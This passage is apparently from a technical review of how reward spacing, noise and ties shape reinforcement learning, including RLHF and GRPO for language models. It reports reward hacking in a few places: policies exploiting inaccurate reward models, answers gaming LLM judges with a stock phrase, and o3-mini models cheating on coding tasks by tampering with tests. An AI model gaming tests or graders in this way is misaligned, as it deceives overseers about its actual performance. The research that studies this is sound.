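van Seijen and colleagues propose that learning fails because the gaps differ too much from state to state. They measure this by the standard deviation of log₁₀ of the gaps, leaving out states where the gap is zero. The corridor scores 0.31 under the goal-only reward and 0.59 under the two-exit reward. Multiplying all the rewards leaves the score unchanged. As a possible explanation, they suggest that training on squared errors pushes a network towards errors of similar size everywhere. An error that is harmless in a state with a gap of 0.2 can reverse the choice in a state with a gap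 of 0.01.

To test the idea, they learned the logarithms of the values, which evens out the gaps without changing the best policy. Suppose the discount is 0.5 and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. One step away, moving forward is worth 1 and moving back is worth 0.25. Eleven steps away, the same moves are worth about 0.00098 and 0.00024. The first gap is about a thousand times the second, but after taking logarithms both are 1.39, because the forward move is worth four times as much in both places. Their method adds a small constant before taking the logarithm, so that the result is finite even when the value is zero, and it learns positive and negative rewards separately.

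With logarithms, the agent also learned the chain task at low discounts. A version of DQN with the same change performed strongly on 55 Atari games at a discount of 0.96, whereas ordinary DQN did best at 0.99. Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that something else also contributed to the Atari results. Their method did worse on these games at much lower discounts.

Advantage learning multiplies all the gaps by the same factor once its estimates have settled, so uneven gaps cannot explain its success. The two findings are compatible if performance depends on the size of each gap relative to the errors in that state's estimates. Multiplying the rewards enlarges the errors along with the gaps, whereas advantage learning enlarges the gaps without changing the best action's value. Logarithms enlarge the small gaps relative to the large ones.

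### Reward models that barely separate answers

For a language model that produces whole answers, the spacing is how far apart a reward model scores those answers. Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank correctly, which ignores these distances. Razin and colleagues instead study reward variance, the variance of the reward over answers the current policy gives to a prompt. It is low when the policy's likely answers all get similar rewards, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

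Their first theorem concerns the time that gradient flow needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. If V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, this time is at least

C × V^(−1/3)

The constant C depends on the desired increase, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer, and how strongly the parameters affect the model's scores. The bound doubles when the variance falls to an eighth of its value. It applies to both the reward used in training and the ground truth reward, which represents what people want.

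The proof uses the fact that the gradient shrinks as the reward variance falls. Training could still start slowly and then progress rapidly if the gradient grew quickly, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives shrink, which prevents that growth.

Training can take longer than the bound, which is only a minimum. With two answers and a separate score for each, halving the difference between their rewards cuts the variance to a quarter and doubles the training time, so training time scales as the variance to the power −1/2.

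A policy can start with high reward variance and still learn the best action slowly. In the three-action trap, rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 give an initial variance of 0.20, while rewards of 1, 0 and 0 give only 0.01. The policy still takes far longer to learn the best action with the first set of rewards, because the variance becomes tiny once it almost always takes the second action.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model can rank almost every pair of answers wrongly and still train a policy quickly, as long as it gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others. The training time is then at most proportional to one over that answer's initial probability. The best reward model therefore depends on the starting policy, because a large reward for an answer that the policy almost never gives adds little reward variance.

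### An experiment with seven reward functions

Razin and colleagues tested these results on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions. They used ArmoRM, an existing high-quality reward model, as the ground truth and to label the preference data. They trained five new reward models on data that differed in the share of prompts that came with pairs of Pythia's own answers. The remaining prompts came with answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

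Another reward function ranked all the answers in the same order as the ground truth but with smaller gaps between their rewards. This compressed reward leaves the best policy unchanged. All the rewards were put on a common scale before they were compared.

| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
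| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% |

They then trained Pythia on each reward for six epochs, or passes through the prompts, using a variant of REINFORCE. Training on the compressed reward raised the ground truth reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the ground truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself.

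After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.982 with the increase in the training reward and at 0.834 with the increase in the ground truth reward. Accuracy on Pythia's own answers correlated negatively with both, at −0.762 and −0.283. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the ground truth increase, with a correlation of 0.940. These figures come from at most seven reward functions, one of which Razin and colleagues built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so they are weak evidence of how accuracy and training speed are related in general.

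The inaccurate models' advantage was temporary. With longer training, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner under these models and could fall, because the policy learned to exploit their mistakes. A second experiment, with publicly available reward models, showed the same problem. The least accurate one induced the highest variance in every language model tested and produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in the ground truth reward.

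In preliminary experiments, simply multiplying all rewards to raise their variance did not change the pattern. Razin and colleagues point out that sampling noise can dominate estimates of a small gradient, and that multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise as well as the gradient.

Similarly, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels a uniform compression of the rewards but not a change in their relative spacing. If a group contains three answers with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, their advantages are 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41. If the middle reward falls to 0.1, the advantages become 1.41, −0.59 and −0.82. The ranking is the same, but the update now makes the middle answer less likely instead of more likely.

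### Selecting answers instead of training

A reward model can also improve answers without training the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so every strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves the result unchanged. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, even if it gives the answers nearly equal scores.

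The KL-regularised optimum depends on the size of the differences between rewards. With a KL coefficient of λ = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the better of two answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while a difference of 0.1 multiplies them by e, or about 2.7. If the reference policy gives the better answer 1% of the time, the optimal policy gives it about 99.6% of the time when the difference is 1, and about 2.7% of the time when the difference is 0.1.

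| Difference in reward | Better answer, KL-regularised | Better answer, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 47% |

A reward model that performs well in best-of-N tests can therefore fail in training. This may happen because the differences between its rewards are too small for the chosen λ, because low reward variance slows training, or for both reasons.

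### Transforming reward-model scores

The distances between a reward model's scores come from the way developers train it. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j is

1/(1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

A score difference of 2 corresponds to people preferring the higher-scored answer 88% of the time, and a difference of 4 corresponds to 98%. The spacing thus reflects how consistently people prefer one answer to another. A trivial improvement can produce a large difference in score if everyone notices it.

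*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argues that these scores fail to capture diminishing returns, since they treat an improvement to a good answer the same as an equal improvement to a bad one. The proposed remedy is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and replace the reward with

u = log [ 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))) ]

This is the log-probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. It always increases with r, so for a single prompt the best answer and the result of best-of-N sampling stay the same. The spacing changes considerably:

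| Improvement relative to the reference | Change in r | Change in u |
|---|---|---|
| From −2 to 0 | 2 | 1.43 |
| From 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| From 2 to 4 | 2 | 0.11 |

At λ = 0.1, the last improvement multiplies an answer's odds by e²⁰ under the original score and by about 3 under the transformed one. The transformed score therefore rewards improving bad answers more than improving good ones.

The choice of reference answer matters only after the transformation. Without it, changing the reference just adds a constant to all the scores for one prompt, which changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the KL-regularised optimum. The reference score determines where the transformed reward flattens, so a higher reference leaves larger differences between the rewards for good answers.

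The transformation can change which answer is best when developers add several rewards together. Suppose one answer scores 6 for helpfulness and −2 for safety relative to the reference, and another scores 1.5 for both. The first has the higher total, 4 against 3. After the transformation, the totals are −2.13 and −0.40, so the second answer is better. An answer can no longer make up for a serious failing on one measure with an extreme score on the other.

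*InfAlign*, by Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), also transforms rewards for language-model training. Razin and colleagues note that work on such transformations has not accounted for how they affect policy gradient training. Their theorem suggests that the effect could be substantial. If a policy gives answers with scores of 2 and 4 equally often, the log-probability transformation reduces the reward variance from 1 to about 0.003. Learning to prefer the better answer should then be much slower, unless the training algorithm rescales the rewards for each prompt.

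## Noise in the reward

A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, however its designers have transformed the scores. Many other rewards vary at random because sensors misread, people judge the same answer differently, and automatic checkers pass wrong solutions. The noisy-choice models assume that the agent already knows the values of its actions, so they predict that such noise makes no difference as long as the expected rewards stay the same. An agent that has to learn these values from noisy samples can behave differently.

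### When noise leaves the best policy unchanged

Zero-mean noise adds to each reward a random error that averages zero for every transition. Q\* depends only on expected rewards, so this noise does not change any Q\*-value or action gap in any environment, even if the errors are larger for some actions than for others.

Random label flips affect checkers that give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer with the same probability, its true positive rate, and every wrong answer with another, its false positive rate. Youden's index, J, is the first rate minus the second. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that

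expected reward = J × true reward + false positive rate

If the checker passes 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, and J, the difference between the two pass rates, is 0.7. For a single answer, the expected reward is J times the true reward plus a constant, so the best policy stays the same whenever J is above 0. At J = 0 all answers have the same expected reward, and below 0 wrong answers have the highest.

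The scaling still matters if training includes a KL penalty. In the earlier example, where the reference policy is correct 10% of the time and λ = 1, this checker lowers the accuracy of the KL-regularised optimum from 23% to 18%.

Errors that depend on the answer are more dangerous. Cai and colleagues cite findings that language models used as judges pass between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers, 95% of wrong answers that contain such a phrase, and 10% of other wrong answers. If the phrase appears in 1% of the model's wrong answers, J is 0.79, but wrong answers with the phrase have the highest expected reward. As the model learns to use the phrase, J falls, reaching −0.05 once every wrong answer contains it. A high average J measured before training therefore does not guarantee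 that the best policy will stay the same.

Some answer-dependent errors do less harm. For example, a rule-based checker may reject correct answers more often when their format is unusual. Correct answers in the expected format still earn the highest average reward, but those in an unusual format now earn less on average.

### An unlucky early draw

Even zero-mean noise can mislead an agent that chooses its own samples. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so B is better on average. The agent tries each once and then takes whichever has the higher average so far. If B gives 0 on its first trial, which has a 40% chance of happening, the agent never tries B again. If B always gave 0.6, the agent would choose it every time after the two initial trials.

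Exploration lets the agent recover, but slowly. With ε = 0.1, the agent tries B on one step in twenty after the bad draw. B needs five more trials, on average, to bring its mean reward back up to 0.5, which takes about 100 steps. A lucky first draw is much easier to correct. If B's first reward is 1, the agent keeps choosing B and soon learns its true value.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. They argue that people and organisations that repeat what has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk itself. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to learners who sample a seemingly inferior option less often but don't avoid it completely.

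If a Boltzmann agent with β = 5 lowers its estimate for B to 0 while its estimate for A stays at 0.5, it still chooses B about 8% of the time. If both estimates start at 0.5 and a step size of 0.1 lowers B's only to 0.45, it chooses B 44% of the time. This fits Denrell and March's finding that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias. They add that such adaptation also makes learners stay longer with options that really are bad.

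### A preference for the less variable option

*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves that ε-greedy agents can learn to avoid variance even when it doesn't lower the average reward. In the paper's example, one lever always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent estimates each lever's value as its average reward so far.

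The safe lever's average is always 0, so the agent prefers the risky lever exactly when that lever's total payout is above zero. With ε = 0.1, it pulls the risky lever on 95% of steps when the total is above zero and on 5% when it is below.

The payouts are fair, so the expected total stays at zero. But the total changes 19 times as often when it is positive as when it is negative, so over a long run its average distance from zero is about √19, or 4.4, times as large when it is positive. For the expected total to stay at zero, the total must be negative about 4.4 times as often as it is positive. The agent therefore prefers the risky lever only about 19% of the time. With exploration included, it pulls that lever on about 22% of steps, although the two levers are equally good.

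This share shrinks as ε does. Haupt and Narayanan prove that the agent chooses the safe action with probability approaching 1 if ε falls to zero slowly enough that exploration never stops. The proof assumes that the safe action has no noise and that the others have symmetric noise. In simulations, agents also preferred the safe action when the noise was asymmetric. When every good action was noisy, agents favoured the least noisy one but did not always choose it.

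When two actions have the same expected return, preferring the safe one does not reduce the expected return. In another simulation, the risky action was better on average, with payouts spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, but agents still favoured the safe action for a long time. The theory guarantees that they eventually choose the better one.

Haupt and Narayanan also tested ways to remove the bias. Dividing each payout by the square root of the agent's probability of choosing that action makes the agent indifferent to risk when there are two actions and enough exploration. Dividing by the probability itself gives unbiased value estimates, but it made agents prefer the risky action. Adding a large enough bonus for rarely tried actions works with any number of actions.

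In tasks with several steps, noise can also attract a Q-learning agent through the same overestimation that affects DQN. Suppose a state has two actions that are both worth 0, but their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher estimate averages 0.56, so moving to that state looks better than it is until the errors shrink.

### Variable payoffs and human choices

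People also respond to noise when they learn from experience. Erev and Barron (2005), in *On Adaptation, Maximization, and Reinforcement Learning Among Cognitive Strategies*, analysed repeated choices between two options with immediate feedback. They describe a payoff variability effect, in which highly variable payoffs make people's choices more random.

One possible explanation is that people rely on a few remembered outcomes. Suppose someone compares the certain 0.5 from A with a single remembered payout from B. They choose B 60% of the time if it pays 1 with probability 0.6, and 40% of the time if it pays 1 with probability 0.4. Someone who knew the averages would always choose B in the first case and never in the second.

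When the variable option is the worse one, reliance on small samples makes people choose it too often, whereas the hot stove effect makes them avoid it.

In Erev and Barron's account, people learn which of several strategies to use. *Instance-Based Decision Making Model of Repeated Binary Choice* reproduces the departures from the best choice with a model based on remembered instances, without learning among strategies. A Boltzmann model with fixed β predicts no payoff variability effect.

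### Noisy rewards for simulated robots

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, trained PPO on four simulated robots with several kinds of noise in the reward. One was zero-mean Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 1.5 or 2. In another, random numbers between −1 and 1 replaced 10% to 40% of the rewards, which scales the expected reward down. In a third, the random numbers came from the full range of possible rewards, which usually also adds a constant to the expected reward. The table gives average performance on the true reward, where higher is better.

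| Training reward | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2,123 | 2,621 | 2,222 | −4.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 2,699 | 2,736 | 2,049 | −10.1 |
| Replacement between −1 and 1 | 2,744 | 2,779 | 1,955 | −7.7 |
| Replacement from the full range | 2,649 | 2,030 | 1,929 | −31.4 |

Gaussian noise doubled the loss on Reacher, where errors of this size on every step are large compared with the return over a whole episode, which is about −5. It also lowered performance on Walker2d by 8%. But on Hopper, all three kinds of noise raised performance by at least 25%. Chen and colleagues suggest that mild noise helps PPO explore there, and report that other researchers have seen the same thing. The full-range results are less informative about Hopper and Walker2d because their episodes end when the robot falls, so the added constant could change the best policy.

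To handle this noise, Chen and colleagues train a second network to predict the reward from the state, the action and the next state. The network divides the range of rewards into intervals and predicts the most probable interval rather than the average reward. This can recover the true reward even when the errors shift the average, as long as the interval containing the true reward remains the most common.

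Chen and colleagues tested their method with errors that move rewards between intervals and can change the best policy. A version that estimated the intervals instead of being given them achieved the best result, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 settings. The best existing method that needed no information about the errors did so in 12. Another existing method calculated unbiased rewards from the exact error probabilities, but it did worse than ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Chen and colleagues suspect this was because it ignores the state and action and has a scaling setting that is hard to choose.

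### How label flips affect GRPO

Rad and colleagues ask whether a noisy checker only slows a language model's learning or also changes the outcome. They model GRPO without a KL penalty, using small steps and large groups of answers. For one correct and one wrong answer, each with its own score, the probability p of the wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the checker's verdicts. Group normalisation makes the average advantage of correct answers exceed that of wrong ones by J/σ. One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the policy gradient, and the other comes from converting a change in scores into a change in probability.

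Everything except J is positive as long as p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning:

- If J is above 0, the probability of a wrong answer falls towards 0.
- If J is 0, the average update is zero and the probability has no tendency to rise or fall.
- If J is below 0, the probability of a wrong answer rises towards 1.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with J above 0 changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. This factor of two cannot hold throughout training, because σ also depends on p. If q is the checker's overall pass rate, then

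q = true positive rate − Jp

σ² = q(1 − q)

Without false negatives, the checker passes nearly every answer once the model is nearly always right. The standard deviation therefore shrinks to about √(Jp), and dividing by it speeds up learning. The equation becomes dp/dt ≈ −η√J p^(3/2), which gives

p ≈ 4/(η²Jt²)

With false negatives, the checker goes on rejecting some correct answers however good the model becomes. The standard deviation levels off at σ₀ = √(FNR × (1 − FNR)), where FNR is the false negative rate, so

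p ≈ σ₀/(ηJt)

Noise can therefore change the form of convergence as well as its speed. With only false positives, the decline is still 1/t², as with a perfect checker, but any constant rate of false negatives changes it to 1/t. Integrating the full equation from even odds gives the following times, in units of 1/η.

| Probability of a wrong answer | Perfect checker | J = 0.7, 30% false positives | J = 0.7, 20% false positives, 10% false negatives |
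|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 20 | 24 | 52 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 76 | 443 |

Both noisy checkers have the same J. With the one that gives no false negatives, training takes about 20% longer than with a perfect checker to reach the lower error rates. With the one that does, training takes 1.5 times as long as with a perfect checker to reach an error rate of 10%, and seven times as long to reach 0.1%.

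When J is positive, probability concentrates on one correct answer and spreads evenly among the wrong ones. If there are many wrong answers, this spread also makes their combined probability fall more slowly, at half the rate in the extreme case.

### Noise with a KL penalty

A KL penalty makes the final policy depend on the noise even when J is positive. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, training settles between the extremes. The model ends up better than the reference policy if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and worse if J is negative.

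Take the earlier case of GRPO with a reference policy that is correct 10% of the time, an exact KL penalty and λ = 1. The reward and the penalty balance at these accuracies:

| Reward | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 45% |
| 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 31% |
| Perfect checker plus zero-mean noise with standard deviation 1 | 22% |
| 50% false positives, 50% false negatives | 10% |
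| 60% false positives, 50% false negatives | 8% |

Zero-mean noise in the reward does not change the KL-regularised optimum, but it changes the policy that GRPO converges to, and more training would not undo the change. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which includes the noise, so the advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one shrinks while the KL penalty stays the same.

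### A coding experiment with false verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used GRPO with eight answers per group and no KL penalty. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, which the researchers flipped at random with fixed probabilities. The table gives accuracy on 594 validation problems after two epochs (1,410 steps), averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was 12.8%.

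| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of each change fits the theory. But none of the noisy runs reached the clean run's 20.8% accuracy within the training budget, so the experiment does not show that they would eventually match it. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what longer training would do.

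The two runs with J = 0.3 show that J alone does not determine the speed of learning. Rad and colleagues present the runs as support for the predicted tails, but under that prediction the run without false negatives should eventually do better, and it did worse.

The full equation explains this result better than the tails do. At J = 0.3, it predicts that the model learns faster from a checker with only false negatives while it gets a question wrong more than half the time, and faster from a checker with only false positives once its error rate falls below half. At an error rate of 87%, close to the model's starting average, learning should be about 2.3 times as fast with the checker that has only false negatives. With groups of eight, this advantage shrinks to about 25%, because 73% of groups contain no pass and so contribute nothing. The model was still wrong on most problems when training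 stopped, so this experiment could not test the tails.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the equation predicts. At the starting error rate, learning with a perfect checker should be more than ten times as fast as unlearning with J = −0.1, yet the model lost more accuracy at J = −0.1 than it gained with the perfect checker. Rad and colleagues suggest that answers may have grown too long as the model got worse. The training software gives truncated answers a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and could have pushed J further down.

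### Correcting for a checker's errors

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to adjust training for known error rates. The backward correction subtracts the false positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J, so that the average reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies the policy gradient by that rate for a passed answer and by that rate minus 1 for a failed answer. The weights for a checker with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives are as follows.

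| Method | Pass | Fail | Average, correct answer | Average, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

The forward weights are the observed rewards minus 0.8, so 0.8 acts as a baseline. The backward correction also subtracts a constant, then multiplies by 1/J. Neither therefore changes the direction of REINFORCE's average update under random flips. Like any baseline, both can still change the effect of individual samples, and the forward weights make the policy less likely to settle on the first answer that happens to pass.

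GRPO's group normalisation would cancel both corrections, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected weights directly in place of the group-normalised advantages. Their comparisons with uncorrected GRPO therefore change both the normalisation and the treatment of noise, and the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

With random flips at these error rates, both corrections outperformed uncorrected training and nearly matched training on true verdicts. The backward correction did worse when its assumed error rates were too high, because dividing by a smaller J amplifies the noise. The forward correction was less sensitive to such mistakes.

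In a harder test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the errors depended on the format of the answer. The false positive rate was 20% for all formats, while the false negative rate was 5% for standard formats and 45% for unusual ones. J was therefore 0.75 for standard formats and 0.35 for unusual ones, so correct answers still passed more often than wrong ones in both cases. Yet uncorrected training reduced average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training raised accuracy to 31.2% with the backward correction and to 31.9% with the forward correction.

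This is evidence against using J alone to predict whether training will succeed. The corrected runs learned from verdicts with the same error rates, so the difference in outcome came from how the updates used the verdicts. The errors were also not independent across samples. A hash of the question and solution decided each flip, so a wrong solution that passed once would pass every time it was repeated exactly.

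Cai and colleagues also trained models with real checkers. They cite a study in which more than 38% of the answers a rule-based checker marked wrong were correct. In one of their remedies, a small language model rechecks some of the failed answers and can mark them correct. They use these rechecks either to change the rewards or to estimate the false negative rate for the forward correction. The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks.

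| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Rules with appeals | Appeals with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

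The rule-based checker rejected many correct answers, but every model still did better when trained with it than with the language-model judge. Training with the judge left Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct worse than it started. Appeals alone lowered accuracy on three of the four models compared with the rule-based checker, even though appeals should reduce false negatives. This is probably because the small model also overturned some correct rejections, which would add false positives. The forward correction gave the highest average for every model, although here too it changed the normalisation.

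### Random rewards

A checker that ignores the answer has J = 0. Every policy is then optimal, and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no change on average. Individual updates still move the policy, because some answers in a finite group score higher than others by chance. These random movements shrink as one over the square root of the group size and do not systematically favour correct answers.

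*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that Qwen models improved after training on random rewards. Clipping and contamination are two rival explanations for the improvement.

Clipping can make training on random rewards favor tokens that were already likely. Suppose clipping takes effect once a token's probability has changed by 20% since the model wrote the answer. A token that started at 0.05 can cross the limit in either direction, at 0.04 or 0.06. For a token that started at 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72, but the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore remove updates that lower this token's probability but never updates that raise it. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so the updates left after clipping tend to make likely tokens more likely. This helps if the model's most likely answers are better than its average ones.

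Contamination means the model saw the benchmark questions before reinforcement learning. Training might then bring out memorised answers without improving the model's ability to solve new problems. Contamination does not explain why random rewards would move the policy in a consistent direction, but it and the clipping explanation could both be true. Clipping could make the model favour its most likely answers, and memorisation could make those answers correct.

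If clipping is responsible for the gain, the gain should disappear when each batch of answers is used for only one update, because the probabilities have not yet changed and so nothing is clipped. If contamination is responsible, there should be no gain on questions written after the model's original training.

Rad and colleagues' run with J = 0 suggests that random rewards do not help every Qwen model on every task. The run used clipping and assigned rewards by coin flip, but the model's accuracy on Python problems rose by only 0.6 points, compared with 8.0 points when true verdicts set the rewards.

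## Several optimal policies and situations not met in training

When rewards are random, every policy is optimal, but clipping can push a language model towards its most likely answers. Less extreme ties are common. For example, a checker that gives 1 to every correct answer rewards two correct proofs equally, so any mixture of the two earns the full reward. An optimum-preserving change keeps all these mixtures optimal, and which one a trained model ends up with depends on the starting policy, the update rule and chance.

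The reward also doesn't determine how the agent should act in situations that never come up in training, since its actions there don't affect the reward it receives.

### Where the best policy jumps

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies the mapping from reward functions to optimal policies and proves that it jumps wherever several actions are tied for best. Suppose actions A and B are tied in some state. Xu raises the Q\*-value of B by a small amount ε, leaves the values of the other tied actions alone, and works out which rewards would produce these values:

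R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected value of max Q(s′, a′)

No reward has to change by more than (1 + γ)ε. However small ε is, B becomes the only best action, so an optimal agent that used to choose A must switch completely. An agent that divided its choices evenly among m tied actions must move (m − 1)/m of its probability to B, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten.

The behaviour changes abruptly, but the values change only slightly. An agent that ignores the change and keeps choosing A loses only ε. A small enough change can remove actions from the set of best ones, but it cannot add an action that was clearly worse.

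Xu's theorem covers exact ties, and the extension to near-ties is informal. When the best action leads by a small margin, the policy jumps only once a reward change closes that margin.

Designers can deliberately use ties between optimal policies. If a model earns the same reward for a correct answer in free text and in a structured format, a tiny bonus for the structured format makes it strictly best. A small length penalty does the same for short answers. Xu expects such additions to make behaviour "snap" to the new style instead of shifting gradually.

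Without a tie-breaker, the model may settle on a policy that its designers dislike. A model rewarded only for correct final answers has no reason to follow formatting instructions or to show the reasoning it actually used. Xu cites OpenAI's o3-mini models, which learned to cheat on coding tasks when the grader could not detect tampering with the tests, but did not when a stricter grader penalised tampering. This is weak evidence for a cliff, because the stricter grader greatly changed the reward for cheating, and any account of learning from rewards would predict a change in behaviour.

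### Does a trained policy jump too?

Xu also proves that an entropy bonus removes the jump. If no reward changes by more than ε, the total probability that moves between actions in any state is at most

ε / (2α(1 − γ))

where α is the weight of the bonus. The same bound holds for a KL penalty of weight α, because the reference policy acts like an extra reward that stays fixed.

Even when the optimal policy varies smoothly with the reward, a small change in reward can shift it a lot. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two correct answers, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.01 to one of them. The table shows how often the KL-regularised optimum gives that answer. Natural gradient flow without a penalty passes through the same policies, with λ = 1/t, so the table also shows how long training must last for the bonus to matter.

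| KL weight λ | Time t without a penalty | Share of the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 99.995% |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used weight for the KL penalty. At that weight, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy makes one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under the optimal policy. The less likely answer then has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴³, which is effectively zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the policy cannot collapse, because it proves that the KL-regularised optimum gives every action some probability, provided the reference policy does, but this proof does not rule out probabilities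 that small.

Whether a regularised policy appears to jump depends on the size of the reward change relative to λ and on how long training lasts. A tie-breaker of size ε has little effect under natural gradient flow until training time t is around 1/ε, which may be long after a developer stops training.

GRPO can bring the jump back. If all eight answers in a group are correct and receive equal rewards, every advantage is zero. If four of them then receive a bonus of 0.01, the mean rises by 0.005 and the standard deviation is also 0.005, so the advantages become +1 and −1. A bonus of 0.001 gives practically the same result. Once a model answers a question correctly every time, a trivial style preference therefore produces advantages as large as those that earlier separated right answers from wrong ones. A KL penalty outside the normalisation does not necessarily prevent this. With exact gradients,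 λ = 1 and a reference policy that splits evenly between the two styles, the normalised advantage outweighs the penalty until the favoured style has practically all the probability.

### One correct answer displaces the others

Ordinary policy gradients do not preserve a mix of answers, even when those answers earn exactly the same reward. Rad and colleagues group a model's answers into recurring types and track each type's probability under GRPO. If the checker is informative (J above 0), the correct type with the highest initial probability eventually displaces all the other correct types, although the checker scores them identically.

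Suppose A and B are two correct types, each with its own score. Under gradient flow with rewards of 0 and 1, the difference between their scores grows at the rate

(probability of A − probability of B) × probability of a wrong answer

The more common type therefore increases its lead. GRPO's normalisation and random label flips multiply all the updates by the same factor, which changes the speed of learning but not its path.

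The model in the next table starts with a 6% chance of giving answer A, a 4% chance of answer B, and a 90% chance of one particular wrong answer.

| Probability of a wrong answer | A's share of correct answers, gradient flow | A's share, natural gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 82% | 60% |
| 1% | 92% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 60% |

Most of the loss of B happens while the model is learning to answer correctly. After that, the wrong answers that cause the loss become rare, so B fades slowly. A developer who stops training at 90% accuracy would keep more of B than one who continues to 99.9%.

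If A and B start with equal probability, exact gradients keep them equal. With sampled gradients, one type will happen to appear more often in the first few groups, and the update then increases its lead. Two training runs with different random seeds can therefore settle on different answers.

Training also cannot create a type of answer that starts with zero probability, since the model never samples it. Rad and colleagues connect this with reports that reinforcement learning mainly improves a model's first attempt at a problem, but may shrink the range of problems it can solve in many attempts.

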